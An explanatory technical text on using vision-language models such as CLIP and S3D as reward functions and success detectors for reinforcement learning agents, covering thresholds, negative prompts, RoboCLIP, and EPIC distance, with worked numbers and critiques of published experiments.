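At τ = 0.1, the goal prompt has a probability of 0.33, not much more than the 0.25 that each of four equally good prompts would have. With a threshold of 0.8, the same frame earns a reward at the lower temperature, where the probability is 0.93, but not at τ = 0.1. Adding one negative prompt with a similarity of 0.295 lowers the probability from 0.93 to 0.59.

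The last row is more worrying. Its similarity of 0.20 is lower than that of any prompt in the first row, so the frame may show nothing relevant, perhaps just a bare wall. It still gets the highest probability in the table because the other prompts fit even worse. The softmax has to divide all the probability among the listed prompts, which include "none of these" only if the designer adds it, so a frame that matches none of the prompts can pass as a success.

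### What the list of negatives decides

Rearranging the condition p > β shows what the goal prompt has to beat. Write s for its similarity and s_j for that of negative j. The reward is 1 when

$$s \;>\; \tau\log\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)\;+\;\tau\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

The first term on the right is a soft maximum of the negatives' similarities, slightly above the largest one. The second is the margin set by the threshold. In the first row of the table, the soft maximum is 0.274 and a threshold of 0.9 adds 0.022, so the goal needs a similarity of 0.296, and 0.30 is just enough. The extra negative at 0.295 raises the required similarity to 0.318.

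The soft maximum also grows with the number of negatives. If they are all equally similar to the frame, going from 9 to 59 negatives raises it by about 0.019 at τ = 0.01, which is a lot when the scores within one task span only a few hundredths. A threshold tuned on a short list of negatives may therefore be much too strict for a long one.

Earlier work on Minecraft accounted for list length by subtracting the chance level. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) scores the last 16 frames against a task prompt and negative prompts, and uses the reward max(p − 1/N, 0), where N is the number of prompts. As *FOUNDER* (2025) explains, 1/N is the probability of guessing the right prompt. *RL-GPT* (2024) uses 31 negatives, so it subtracts 1/32. This formula would give rewards of 0.68 and 0.08 for the first two rows of the table. The reward is still dense, so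 the agent gets some reward at every step where the frame fits the goal moderately well. This may help an untrained agent, but it also rewards the agent for not finishing.

The name VLM-SR doesn't always refer to the thresholded version. In its description of reward methods for driving, *DriveMind* (2025) defines VLM-SR as the softmax probability with no threshold and calls it dense. A result reported under that definition gives little information about the original, in which most frames get a reward of exactly zero.

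Baumli and colleagues draw the negatives at random from the environment's tasks and keep them fixed throughout training to avoid random rewards. If the program drew new negatives at every step, the same frame could earn 1 when the close competitor at 0.295 was missing from the list and 0 when it was present. The reward would then change for reasons the agent could neither observe nor influence.

Fixing the list of prompts makes the reward consistent, but a badly drawn list then stays in use until training ends. If the list lacks the prompt that would have prevented a mistake on a frame, CLIP repeats the mistake every time the agent returns to that frame. An agent can learn to exploit a repeatable error much more easily than a random one.

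Random draws from a task set may also produce the wrong kind of negative. Suppose the goal is "lift the mug" and the negatives are "lift the ball" and "lift the book". These prompts differ only in the object, so the comparison mainly tests which object is in view. A close-up of the mug on the table could easily match the goal prompt better than the negatives, even though the mug hasn't been lifted. A useful negative would describe a near miss, such as a hand touching a mug that is still on the table, but nobody would list that as a task for the agent. Baumli and colleagues leave other sources of negatives, such as a language model, to future work.

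### Playhouse and Android

The experiments used two simulated environments. Playhouse is a procedurally generated home that the agent sees through a first-person camera. In *Find* tasks, the agent must locate a named object and get as close to it as possible. In *Lift* tasks, it must also grab and raise the object, and in *Pick and Place* tasks, it must put the object near another one. AndroidEnv is an emulated Android phone. The agent sees the screen and acts by touching, swiping and typing. One set of tasks covers opening ten common apps, such as Gmail or Calculator, and a larger set adds fifty less familiar ones.

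Baumli and colleagues trained the policy from random weights with Muesli, an algorithm that updates the policy directly while also learning a predictive model of the environment. The policy received the goal sentence as an input. They did not fine-tune CLIP on images from either environment. Each training episode used a goal from a training set, and the evaluation used held-out goals. They recorded the simulator's true reward but never gave it to the agent.

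In every family of tasks, the true reward rose along with the CLIP reward. This result is more significant because a different model had scored close to chance on a similar job without fine-tuning. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) tested whether Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images, could tell success from failure in episodes from a related simulated playroom. One plausible explanation is that VLM-SR's task is easier, because the model picks the best description from a list of known tasks, whereas Flamingo had to answer yes or no with nothing to compare against.

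The CLIP reward stayed above the true reward, a gap that Baumli and colleagues call systematic and attribute to CLIP's errors. Those errors are probably not the whole explanation, because the plotted curves compare the CLIP reward during training with the true reward on held-out tasks. The gap may also reflect the agent's difficulty with goals it had never practised.

They also report seeing no reward hacking within their training budget, meaning that the true reward never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising. This rules out one pattern of failure, but an agent can collect some of its rewards for false successes throughout training without causing such a fall. The budget also matters because longer training gives an agent more chances to find frames that CLIP misjudges. Later experiments with yes-or-no rewards did find reward hacking, in one case with no true successes.

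### Precision, recall and the threshold

A detector can give a reward that the agent has not earned (a false positive) or withhold one that it has earned (a false negative). *Precision* is the share of rewards that go to real successes, and *recall* is the share of real successes that get a reward. If 20 of 1,000 frames show the goal and the detector accepts 25 frames, 15 of them correctly, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. With a higher threshold, it might accept only 10 frames, 9 of them correctly, which raises precision to 90% but lowers recall to 45%.

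Varying β over its whole range produces a curve of such pairs. Baumli and colleagues plotted these curves for several CLIP models on a fixed set of Playhouse recordings. The curves improved as the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Rocamonde and colleagues likewise found that larger CLIP models made better rewards for the humanoid. In Playhouse, agents trained with rewards from more accurate models also earned more true reward on held-out tasks. A designer can therefore compare reward models on recordings before training an agent.

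The paper does not report the values of τ and β used in training, or the number of negatives, so it is unclear which point on the curve its agents were trained at. The choice matters because the detector checks every frame, and a single false positive ends the episode. If each frame that does not show the goal had an independent 1% chance of passing, 63% of unsuccessful 100-frame episodes would end with a false success. Errors on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, which lowers the figure, but an agent that learns to reach the frames the detector wrongly accepts will raise it again.

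Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested the effect of a threshold alone. Their baseline agents received a continuous similarity reward on top of a sparse true reward. The similarity came from vision-language models they had fine-tuned on expert play. The researchers then replaced the continuous reward with a single reward of 1, given the first time the similarity passed a threshold. For a reward model that looks only at the current frame, the score rose from 12.4 to 31.2 in Minigrid, a grid world with long sequences of instructions, and from 9.4 to 10.7 in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it fell slightly, from 0.142 to 0.137. The researchers attribute the weak results there to rewards already being too rare, which a stricter detector does not fix.

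Huang and colleagues set their threshold using examples in which the behaviour fulfils the instruction, so that at least a fraction 1 − α of such examples passes. This guarantees a minimum recall. How many failures also pass depends on how far apart the scores of failures and successes lie, which can't be measured from successes alone.

A threshold also helps with models that answer in words. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tuned such a model to judge robot recordings and found that it answered "yes" too often. Accepting a recording only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives on 40 recordings that the researchers had labelled by hand.

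### Wording the goal

On the Android tasks, Baumli and colleagues compared agents trained with four prompt templates:

- "Open [TASK]"
- "Open the [TASK] app"
- "Screenshot of [TASK]"
- "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android"

More descriptive and specific templates worked better, and the choice of template significantly affected the true reward. The researchers suggest that describing the successful state helps more than using an action verb like "open" because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows. An instruction such as "Open Gmail" rarely accompanies a picture of Gmail already open, and may well accompany a picture of the icon to press instead.

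The two better templates change more than the verb, though. They also contain the word "screenshot", which specifies the kind of image, much as "A photo of a …" helps CLIP classify photographs. A template such as "Gmail is open" would separate the effect of describing the end state from that of naming the medium, since it does only the former. If the negatives use the same template, any rise in similarity that all the prompts share cancels in the softmax, so the better wording must have widened the gap between the right app's score and those of the other apps.

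Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, automated the search for a good wording. Their judge is a model that answers in words, but it has the same two kinds of error to balance. They take a few recorded demonstrations and cut each one off at every possible point, which yields many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second model sees examples of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, and the program keeps the proposal if it improves the following score:

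$$\text{share of failures rejected} \;+\; 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

The weight of 0.01 makes the search optimize almost exclusively for avoiding false positives. Recall still matters, because a reward that is never given would be useless for training, but an instruction that makes the judge answer "no" to everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovers once it has found such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

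### When a false positive ends the episode

In VLM-SR, a false positive rewards the agent and ends the episode. True and false successes both earn a reward of 1, but with a discount of 0.99, a real success after 40 steps is worth 0.67 at the start of the episode, while a false one after 10 steps is worth 0.90. Training therefore favours the false success. The problem is worse when the false positive occurs on the way to the goal. If the task is to lift a mug and the episode ends whenever the agent grasps it, the agent can't practise lifting the mug or succeed by chance.

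One advantage of ending the episode is that a false success is rewarded only once. If the episode continued, an agent could stay in a misjudged state and receive a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of up to 100 at this discount factor. The designer has to choose between limiting the reward from an error and letting the agent see what comes after it.

False negatives do less harm than false positives here. If CLIP misses a success, the episode continues, and the agent can keep holding the mug until a clearer frame arrives. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) found the same asymmetry before CLIP existed, in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*. They trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point and flipped some of its rewards at random. The arm learned the task even when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive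 rate rose. An agent that misses some rewards can still learn from the others, but a false positive draws its policy towards a wrong state.

Part of that asymmetry may arise because failures usually far outnumber successes, so equal error rates produce many more false positives than false negatives. If 1% of frames show the goal and the detector wrongly accepts 10% of the rest, only about one reward in eleven is correct. Missing 10% of the successes would remove a tenth of the correct rewards and add no wrong ones. The case for tolerating false negatives also depends on their being scattered. If CLIP never recognises one particular app, the agent gets no reward for opening it, however often it succeeds.

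*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) examines robots that carry out a series of commands, where a success detector decides when each command is finished. The researchers corrupted the detector's output at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10% the errors did no harm. At higher rates false positives hurt performance drastically, probably because the system moved on to the next command too early, while false negatives had a moderate effect. But these artificial errors were independent from one moment to the next, so the detector could soon catch a success it had missed. A real detector that misses a success in one frame is likely to miss it in the next.

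*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) compared two such detectors on real robots. Both were fine-tuned reward models that supplied the reward and could end an episode by declaring success. In one experiment, RoboReward declared 45 false successes, often because the robot had handled the wrong object, and 6 real ones. The paper's own model declared 18 real successes and no false ones. In a second experiment, the robot first had to put corn in a pot, and moved to the next stage when the model declared success. RoboReward often accepted corn that had landed near the pot. The policy trained on its judgements did not improve, and often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

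*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity to choose which frame to judge, and waits until the episode ends to judge it. A small encoder compares every frame with pictures of the completed task, which a video generator produces from the episode's first frame. If no frame comes close enough, the success reward is zero. Otherwise, a separate vision-language model is given the most similar frame, along with the starting frame and a picture of success, and answers 1 or 0. A false positive still earns a reward, but it no longer prevents the agent from continuing to the real goal. The agent also earns a bonus at every step for similarity to the generated video, which is meant to lead it more often to frames worth judging.

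On a faucet-closing task, the judge's accuracy was 42% without the reference pictures and 100% with them. Its accuracy also depended on the choice of frame. When the robot's arm was close to where an expert's would be, the judge was right every time. When the arm was far from that position, the judge accepted 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so its answer did not help distinguish the two. These tests cover only one task. The designer must also supply more than a sentence, because Liu and colleagues need a few expert videos of each task to train the encoder and the video generator.

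## Scoring a whole episode instead of a frame

A picture of a half-open drawer doesn't show whether the robot is opening or closing it. CLIP gives the picture the same embedding in both cases, so any reward computed from that frame alone is also the same. Adding up the rewards of all the frames doesn't recover the direction, because without discounting, an episode's total is the same when its frames run backwards. *Retro-Actions* (2019) builds on this symmetry by using a reversed video of someone opening something as an example of closing it.

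For many tasks, ignoring the order of frames is harmless because the goal is a state. A closed drawer looks closed in the last frame, however it got there. Order matters when the goal is a motion. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that has to run. Running requires the legs to alternate, but an agent rewarded frame by frame earns the most reward by repeating the single pose that looks most like running.

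### How RoboCLIP scores an episode

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rewards the agent once per episode, based on how well a video of the whole episode matches the goal. Its encoder is S3D rather than CLIP. S3D is a video-and-text model trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, with text that describes them. The collection contains no robot manipulation. As with CLIP, training gives matching clips and texts similar embeddings. The data are noisy, so *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (2019), which used the same collection without manual labels, introduced a training method that tolerates narration out of step with the picture.

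The reward takes four steps to compute:

1. The agent acts for 128 steps, and the program stores the camera image from each.
2. The program samples the 128 images down to 32, the clip length S3D was trained on, and crops them to 250 by 250 pixels.
3. S3D's video encoder turns the clip into an embedding **z**^v. The text encoder turns the goal sentence into an embedding **z**^d. If the goal is a demonstration video, the video encoder produces **z**^d instead.
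4. The agent receives the dot product of the two embeddings at the last step T, and zero at every other step:

$$r_T=\mathbf{z}^v\cdot\mathbf{z}^d,\qquad r_t=0\ \text{ for every } t<T$$

Even sampling would keep every fourth image, so a contact that lasts two or three steps could disappear from the clip. Every episode has the same number of steps, so a constant offset in the scores does no harm. But Sontakke and colleagues don't rescale the dot product, so unless S3D fixes the length of its embeddings, an episode can gain reward from a longer embedding as well as from a better direction. Using cosine similarity would remove the effect of length.

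The reward is computed from pixels, but the policy takes the simulator's true state as input, such as the positions of the arm and the drawer. Sontakke and colleagues chose this to isolate the effect of a video-based reward, because the methods they compared against use the true state for both the policy and the reward. The experiments therefore test whether S3D's score can teach a task to an agent that is given the true state, and leave open whether an agent could learn the same task from camera images.

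The learning algorithm is PPO. After training on the S3D score, the researchers either evaluated the policy without further training, which they call zero-shot, or trained it further on the true reward.

### Sentences as goals

Before training any agents, Sontakke and colleagues checked whether S3D's scores carry over from videos of people at home to videos of a simulated robot. For each task they tested from Metaworld, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, they collected 10 videos with varying amounts of true reward and scored them against the descriptions of all the tasks. They then computed the correlation between score and true reward for each pairing of task and description. For each task, the correlation was highest with the correct description. The published correlation matrix covers opening a green drawer, closing it, pushing a red button and turning a faucet.

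The caption of that matrix instead describes its entries as plain similarities between texts and videos. High similarities on the diagonal would show only that S3D can match a video to its task. A reward must score better attempts higher, which high correlations would show. Even if the entries are correlations, 10 videos per task give only a rough estimate, since a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.9.

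The matrix also doesn't show whether S3D detects the direction of motion. A failed attempt at opening shows a closed drawer throughout, and a failed attempt at closing shows an open one, so a model could separate good attempts from bad ones by how the drawer looks in single frames. Testing the model on the same clip played forwards and backwards would remove that clue. *Paxion* (2023) includes a benchmark of this kind, in which a model is given a text and must distinguish the original video from its reversal. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained video models on pairs such as opening and closing, with the forward action, the reversed action and a distractor as possible answers. The need for such training suggests that video models don't reliably learn direction from ordinary captions.

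The first training experiment used three Metaworld tasks with these goal sentences:

- "robot closing green drawer"
- "robot closing black box" (for closing a door)
- "robot pushing red button"

The baselines were GAIL and AIRL, two adversarial imitation learning methods that learn a reward from demonstrations. Each received one demonstration as a sequence of true simulator states. The RoboCLIP agents earned more than twice as much true reward as the baselines on all three tasks, and completed the tasks before any training on the true reward.

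Completing the tasks is a more informative result than the comparison with GAIL and AIRL, which usually need many demonstrations and are severely handicapped by having only one. The tasks are also fairly forgiving, since the arm can complete each one by pushing against the object without grasping anything. The door is called a "black box", an odd name that describes how it looks on screen, so the wording may already take account of what S3D can recognise. Rocamonde and colleagues, who worked on VLM-RM at the same time, describe RoboCLIP's results with language as basic.

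On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a faucet, the arm sometimes approached the object but failed to finish. Sontakke and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy on one demonstration that included the robot's actions. This roughly tripled the reward, and the arm completed the tasks it had left unfinished. The arm had evidently learned something useful from the S3D score, but using a goal sentence was meant to make such a demonstration unnecessary.

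### Demonstration videos as goals

A demonstration video without actions is much easier to obtain, but it is useful only if a program can measure how closely the robot's motion resembles it. RoboCLIP measures this with the dot product of the two videos' embeddings.

Sontakke and colleagues first tried RoboCLIP with videos from the robot's own surroundings in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen whose appearance S3D matches poorly with text. The tasks were to move a kettle, open a sliding cabinet and open a hinged one, each with one demonstration video as the goal. The true reward depends only on how close the object is to its target position, so an arm earns nothing for hovering near the kettle. The RoboCLIP agents learned all three tasks, while GAIL and AIRL agents generally didn't touch the objects.

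The trained robots also copied the demonstrator's habits. In the video for the hinged cabinet, the demonstrator twirls its wrist as it opens the door. The trained robot also twirled its wrist, missed the handle, and opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge. The demonstration for the sliding cabinet followed a wide arc. The trained robot swung through a similar arc, missed on the first swipe, and had to readjust.

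S3D's score therefore rewards the manner of an action as well as its outcome. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that S3D's embeddings encode motion even in a kitchen whose objects it can't recognize. Rewarding manner is useful if the designer cares about style. If the designer only wants the cabinet open, accidental features of one recording become part of the goal, and an episode with a good twirl that leaves the cabinet closed could score higher than one that opens it without a twirl. A sentence such as "robot closing green drawer" doesn't specify the manner.

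The next test used three videos from outside the simulator as goals for the Metaworld tasks of pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door. The first two were stock animations of a hand, one pushing a red button and the other opening a green drawer. The third was a phone video of a person opening a fridge door in the lab's kitchen. GAIL and AIRL did two to three times worse, again with a single demonstration and access to the true state. Since neither animated hands nor people look much like a robot arm, S3D must respond to something besides the actor's appearance. But the two animations showed objects of the same kind and colour as those in the tasks, so the test doesn't show how much of the score came from the motion.

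If no video of the task exists, the designer can edit the embedding of a different one. To make a goal for closing a drawer, Sontakke and colleagues started from a video of a robot pushing a button, subtracted the text embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer":

$$\mathbf{z}^{\text{edited}}=\mathbf{z}^{\text{video}}(\text{push button})-\mathbf{z}^{\text{text}}(\text{button})+\mathbf{z}^{\text{text}}(\text{drawer})$$

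Because the reward is a dot product, it splits into three separate scores:

$$\mathbf{z}^{\text{edited}}\cdot\mathbf{z}^v=\mathbf{z}^{\text{video}}(\text{push button})\cdot\mathbf{z}^v-\mathbf{z}^{\text{text}}(\text{button})\cdot\mathbf{z}^v+\mathbf{z}^{\text{text}}(\text{drawer})\cdot\mathbf{z}^v$$

An episode's score rises with its similarity to the button video and to the text "green drawer", and falls with its similarity to "red button". Any constant offset between text and video embeddings cancels because one text score is added and the other subtracted. The edited goal produced a higher zero-shot reward than the sentence alone. This result comes from a single task, in which the forward push shown in the video is also the motion that closes the drawer.

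More demonstrations may not help RoboCLIP. Sontakke and colleagues found that one video gave a better signal than the blended embeddings of two or four. With a dot product, the score against an average of embeddings equals the average of the separate scores. The agent therefore maximizes its average resemblance to several different motions, and the best compromise between them may not be a successful motion. GAIL, by contrast, improves with more demonstrations.

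### Why CLIP on the last frame gave no signal

Sontakke and colleagues tested whether the method needs video by replacing S3D with CLIP. They computed the similarity between the last image of each episode and a sentence describing the task, and used it as the agent's reward for the episode. They report no useful signal and very poor zero-shot performance, which they attribute to CLIP recognising the objects in a frame but having no information about motion or about completing a task.

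That explanation is hard to square with other results from the same year. VLM-RM taught a humanoid to kneel, and VLM-SR's agents learned to find and lift objects, both from CLIP's judgement of single frames. Many manipulation tasks also end in a visible state, such as an open cabinet, so the last frame often contains the answer. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | S3D with a demonstration | CLIP on the last frame | VLM-RM, kneeling |
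|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the encoder | 32 frames together | 1 frame | Every frame, one at a time |
| Form of the goal | Video | Sentence | Sentence |
| Rewards per episode | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| CLIP model | None | Size not stated | Largest public one |
| Result | Best signal with one video | No useful signal | 100% success |

Model size alone could explain the failure. Rocamonde and colleagues tried four CLIP models on the kneeling task. The largest, ViT-bigG-14, had a success rate of 100%, and the three smaller ones had 0%. Sontakke and colleagues don't give the size of their CLIP model. It is also harder to identify because they describe it as trained on ImageNet, which isn't how Radford and colleagues trained CLIP.

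The images may have been another obstacle. With the humanoid's original textures and camera, kneeling succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. Unsuitable textures and camera angles can therefore greatly reduce success even with the largest model, and a smaller model might well get no useful signal from the same images. But the largest model still got some signal from the original images, so the simulator's appearance is a less complete explanation than model size.

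The reward schedule also differs. In a discussion of the post *VLM-RM: Specifying Rewards with Natural Language*, one of its authors explains that the humanoid receives a reward at every step, and that the CLIP reward typically drops at the end of an episode if the robot falls over. A humanoid that kneels for 90 steps and then topples therefore earns most of the available reward, but the same episode would be a failure if judged by its last frame. Scoring a single frame also means that if the arm hides the cabinet at step 128, no other frame can correct the score.

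CLIP also had only a sentence as its goal, while the S3D agents in the same comparison had demonstration videos. Cui and colleagues had already found that CLIP's rankings in a simulated kitchen were excellent with goal images from that kitchen and no better than chance with text. A fair test of video against images would give CLIP a picture of the finished task. It would also help to use the CLIP score as the reward at every step, and to shuffle S3D's frames to see whether it uses their order. Without such tests, the failure of one CLIP model given a sentence and one frame per episode doesn't show that reward models need video.

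### Frame and episode scores on the same tasks

Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward more evenly. They rebuilt VLM-RM and RoboCLIP on the same learning algorithm, TQC, and added each score to the task's own hand-written reward. Their RoboCLIP uses a newer video encoder, ViCLIP, in place of S3D. Their VLM-RM uses ViT-H-14, one of the models that had failed at kneeling, and trains a small network to predict its scores from the simulator state. The returns on nine HumanoidBench tasks, averaged over three runs with a maximum of 1,000, were:

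| Task | Task reward only | With frame score | With episode score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 | 535 | 737 |
| Run | 648 | 15 | 501 |
| Climb stairs | 283 | 45 | 211 |
| Cross slopes | 515 | 163 | 494 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 850 |
| Sit (simple) | 822 | 294 | 554 |
| Sit (hard) | 512 | 323 | 559 |
| Balance (simple) | 257 | 654 | 216 |
| Balance (hard) | 92 | 107 | 97 |

The frame score ruined running, as expected if it rewards a single running pose. It helped with standing and balancing, where the task is to hold one pose. Sitting is an exception, because it is also a pose but the frame score made it worse. The gains in standing and balancing also show that a CLIP model below the largest size can be useful alongside another reward.

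The episode score beat the frame score on seven of the nine tasks, but it beat the task reward alone on only four, and by a wide margin only on walking and standing. It may have done less damage simply because it carried less weight, since it is added once while frame scores accumulate over the whole episode. If Luo and colleagues left the similarity unscaled, as the original method does, it would be very small compared with a task return in the hundreds. Runs also varied widely. For walking, the standard deviation was 299 with the task reward alone and 195 with the episode score.

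Success rates on ten Metaworld tasks averaged 44% with the task reward alone, 47% with the frame score and 51% with the episode score. Three of the tasks reached 100% under all three rewards, and with five runs per task, differences this small could be chance. The supplement to *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similarly uneven results for RoboCLIP as a baseline. RoboCLIP scored higher than the raw reward on Metaworld's reaching task (45 to 25) but lower on keeping a one-legged robot upright (589 to 646).

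The best evidence for scoring video instead of single frames comes from Luo and colleagues' test of their own method, MVR, which learns from scores for videos from several camera angles. Performance fell when they replaced the video-text similarity with CLIP's image-text similarity and kept the rest of the method the same, including the goals, learning algorithm and reward schedule. However, the two encoders differ in training data as well as in how many frames they process.

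### One reward for 128 actions

An episode score doesn't indicate which of the 128 actions earned it. Suppose the robot reaches the drawer, closes it at step 40 and then waves its arm until the end. PPO receives one number for the whole episode and has to compare many episodes to learn that the push mattered and the waving didn't. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as episodes get longer. A million steps of experience yield a million frame scores but only about 7,800 episode scores. Computation falls by less than feedback does, because the video encoder still processes a quarter of the frames.

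An episode score can also be too coarse for an untrained agent to learn from. If an untrained arm never reaches the drawer, its episodes differ only in how it moves through empty space, and the agent learns from whatever small differences appear in S3D's scores. These differences could favour moving towards the drawer, as they apparently did in the harder Metaworld tasks, or they could be noise. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the rewards from both CLIP-style image models and RoboCLIP as noisy, and heavily dependent on the wording of the task and on how closely the images resemble the training data.

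MVR keeps the video encoder but uses its scores to learn rewards for individual steps. It scores 64-frame segments and trains a network to assign a value to each simulator state, so that segments with higher video scores also have higher average values. The agent can then receive a reward at every step without rendering an image for it. *CLIP-Motion* (2023) uses a much shorter window. It identifies the robot's motion from consecutive observations and gives a preset reward for each kind of motion. Two frames are enough to show which way a drawer is moving, but errors in identifying the motion sometimes made the image-based policies much worse than those trained with the simulator state.

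Sontakke and colleagues found that fine-tuning was sometimes unstable after they switched from the S3D score to the true reward, and they suspect the difference in scale between the two. PPO trains a network to estimate returns, and during the first phase it trains that network only on small similarity scores. The true reward in Metaworld can total hundreds per episode, so after the switch the estimates are far too low, and updates based on them can spoil a policy that already worked. The researchers consider this a minor issue in their own tests, where the policy often completed the task without fine-tuning, but one that needs solving for longer tasks.

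They also had no rule for when to stop, so they trained for a fixed number of steps and kept the saved policy with the highest true reward. VLM-RM selects by CLIP reward, but this selection uses the true reward, which the method is supposed to replace, and it inflates the reported result. If ten equally good policies differed in measured reward only by chance, the highest of the ten rewards would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The selection would also hide a policy that got worse late in training while its S3D score kept rising.

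RoboCLIP works only in computer simulations for now, according to *Once is enough* (2023), USC Viterbi's announcement of the method. On a real robot, there is usually no true reward for choosing a policy, and Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that a person would have to monitor the agent's progress instead.

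## How agreement between reward and goal is measured

Researchers check whether a CLIP reward ranks goal states above other states, whether it rises as a task progresses, and whether an agent trained on it succeeds. A reward can pass one check and fail another. If the goal is for a simulated humanoid to kneel, for example, the reward may score kneeling frames higher than other frames on average but stay flat while the humanoid lowers itself to the floor, so an untrained agent never learns to kneel. It may also score every recorded frame correctly and still train an agent to hold an odd pose that appears in none of them. Each check needs a true reward for comparison, either from the simulator or from a person who labels frames.

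### EPIC distance

The usual check is to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that this takes a lot of computation and that, when the agent fails, the check can't distinguish a wrong reward from a learning algorithm that failed to maximize it. A wrong reward can also produce the right behavior during the check. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward appears to match the user's preferences. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

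The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) measures the distance between two rewards directly on a sample of transitions, without training a policy. The distance should be zero whenever the two rewards always lead to the same best policies. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policies unchanged, and so does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. The shaping terms add an amount when the agent enters a state and subtract it when the agent leaves, so over a long run their total depends only on the starting state.

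EPIC removes any shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. The distance then depends on the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over the sampled transitions:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_1),C(R_2)\big)}{2}}$$

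The distance is 0 if the two rewards correlate perfectly, 0.707 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

Correlation ignores scale and offset, which suits CLIP scores because they all lie in a narrow band well above zero. But the theory behind EPIC assumes an agent that acts forever. If episodes can end early, adding a constant to every score can change which policy is best, even though the EPIC distance between the two versions is still zero. The humanoid task avoids this problem because its episodes all last 100 steps.

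### The simple form for yes-or-no goals

Rocamonde and colleagues used EPIC with a true reward of 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. Both this reward and the CLIP score depend only on the state the agent arrives in, which simplifies the standard form considerably. The first and third expected terms cancel, and the second is just the average reward μ over randomly drawn states:

$$C(R)(s')=R(s')-\mu$$

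Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation. EPIC therefore needs just the plain correlation between CLIP scores and labels.

Write X for the CLIP score of a sampled frame and Y for its label, 1 or 0. Let p be the share of goal frames, m₁ the mean score of the goal frames and m₀ the mean score of the others. The covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]=p\,m_1-p\big(p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0\big)=p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$$

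The standard deviation of Y is √(p(1−p)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_X}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where σ_X is the standard deviation of all the scores together. The correlation is thus the gap between the two mean scores, measured against the overall spread and weighted by how evenly the sample divides into goal and non-goal frames.

In a hypothetical example, 20% of the frames show kneeling. Their mean score is 0.28, the mean for the other frames is 0.25, and the standard deviation across all frames is 0.02. The correlation between the scores and the kneeling labels is then √(0.2 × 0.8) × (0.28 − 0.25) / 0.02 = 0.6, and the distance is √((1 − 0.6) / 2) ≈ 0.447.

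The lemma in Rocamonde and colleagues' appendix gives a slightly different formula, which integrates over the goal states and the other states without dividing each integral by that group's share of all states. In this example it would give 0.4/0.02 × (0.056 − 0.200) = −2.88, which is impossible for a correlation. Their proof is correct and uses the conditional means m₁ and m₀, as above.

### The distance depends on the sample

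The values of p, m₀ and σ_X in the formula all depend on which frames are chosen. In the table below, CLIP scores every kind of pose consistently, and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.016 among the goal frames and also 0.016 among the other frames. This matches the example above, where the gap between the two groups raises the overall standard deviation to 0.02.

| Sample (invented) | Share of goal frames | Mean score, goal | Mean score, other | ρ | EPIC distance |
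|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 20% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Agent that mostly fails | 2% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Agent that kneels half the time | 50% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other frames mostly show a robot on its back | 20% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Other frames mostly show a deep crouch | 20% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

An EPIC distance depends on the frames used to compute it, so distances for different tasks are hard to compare, and a designer can't judge a distance of 0.4 without knowing which frames were used. Several CLIP models are easier to compare when they are scored on the same frames.

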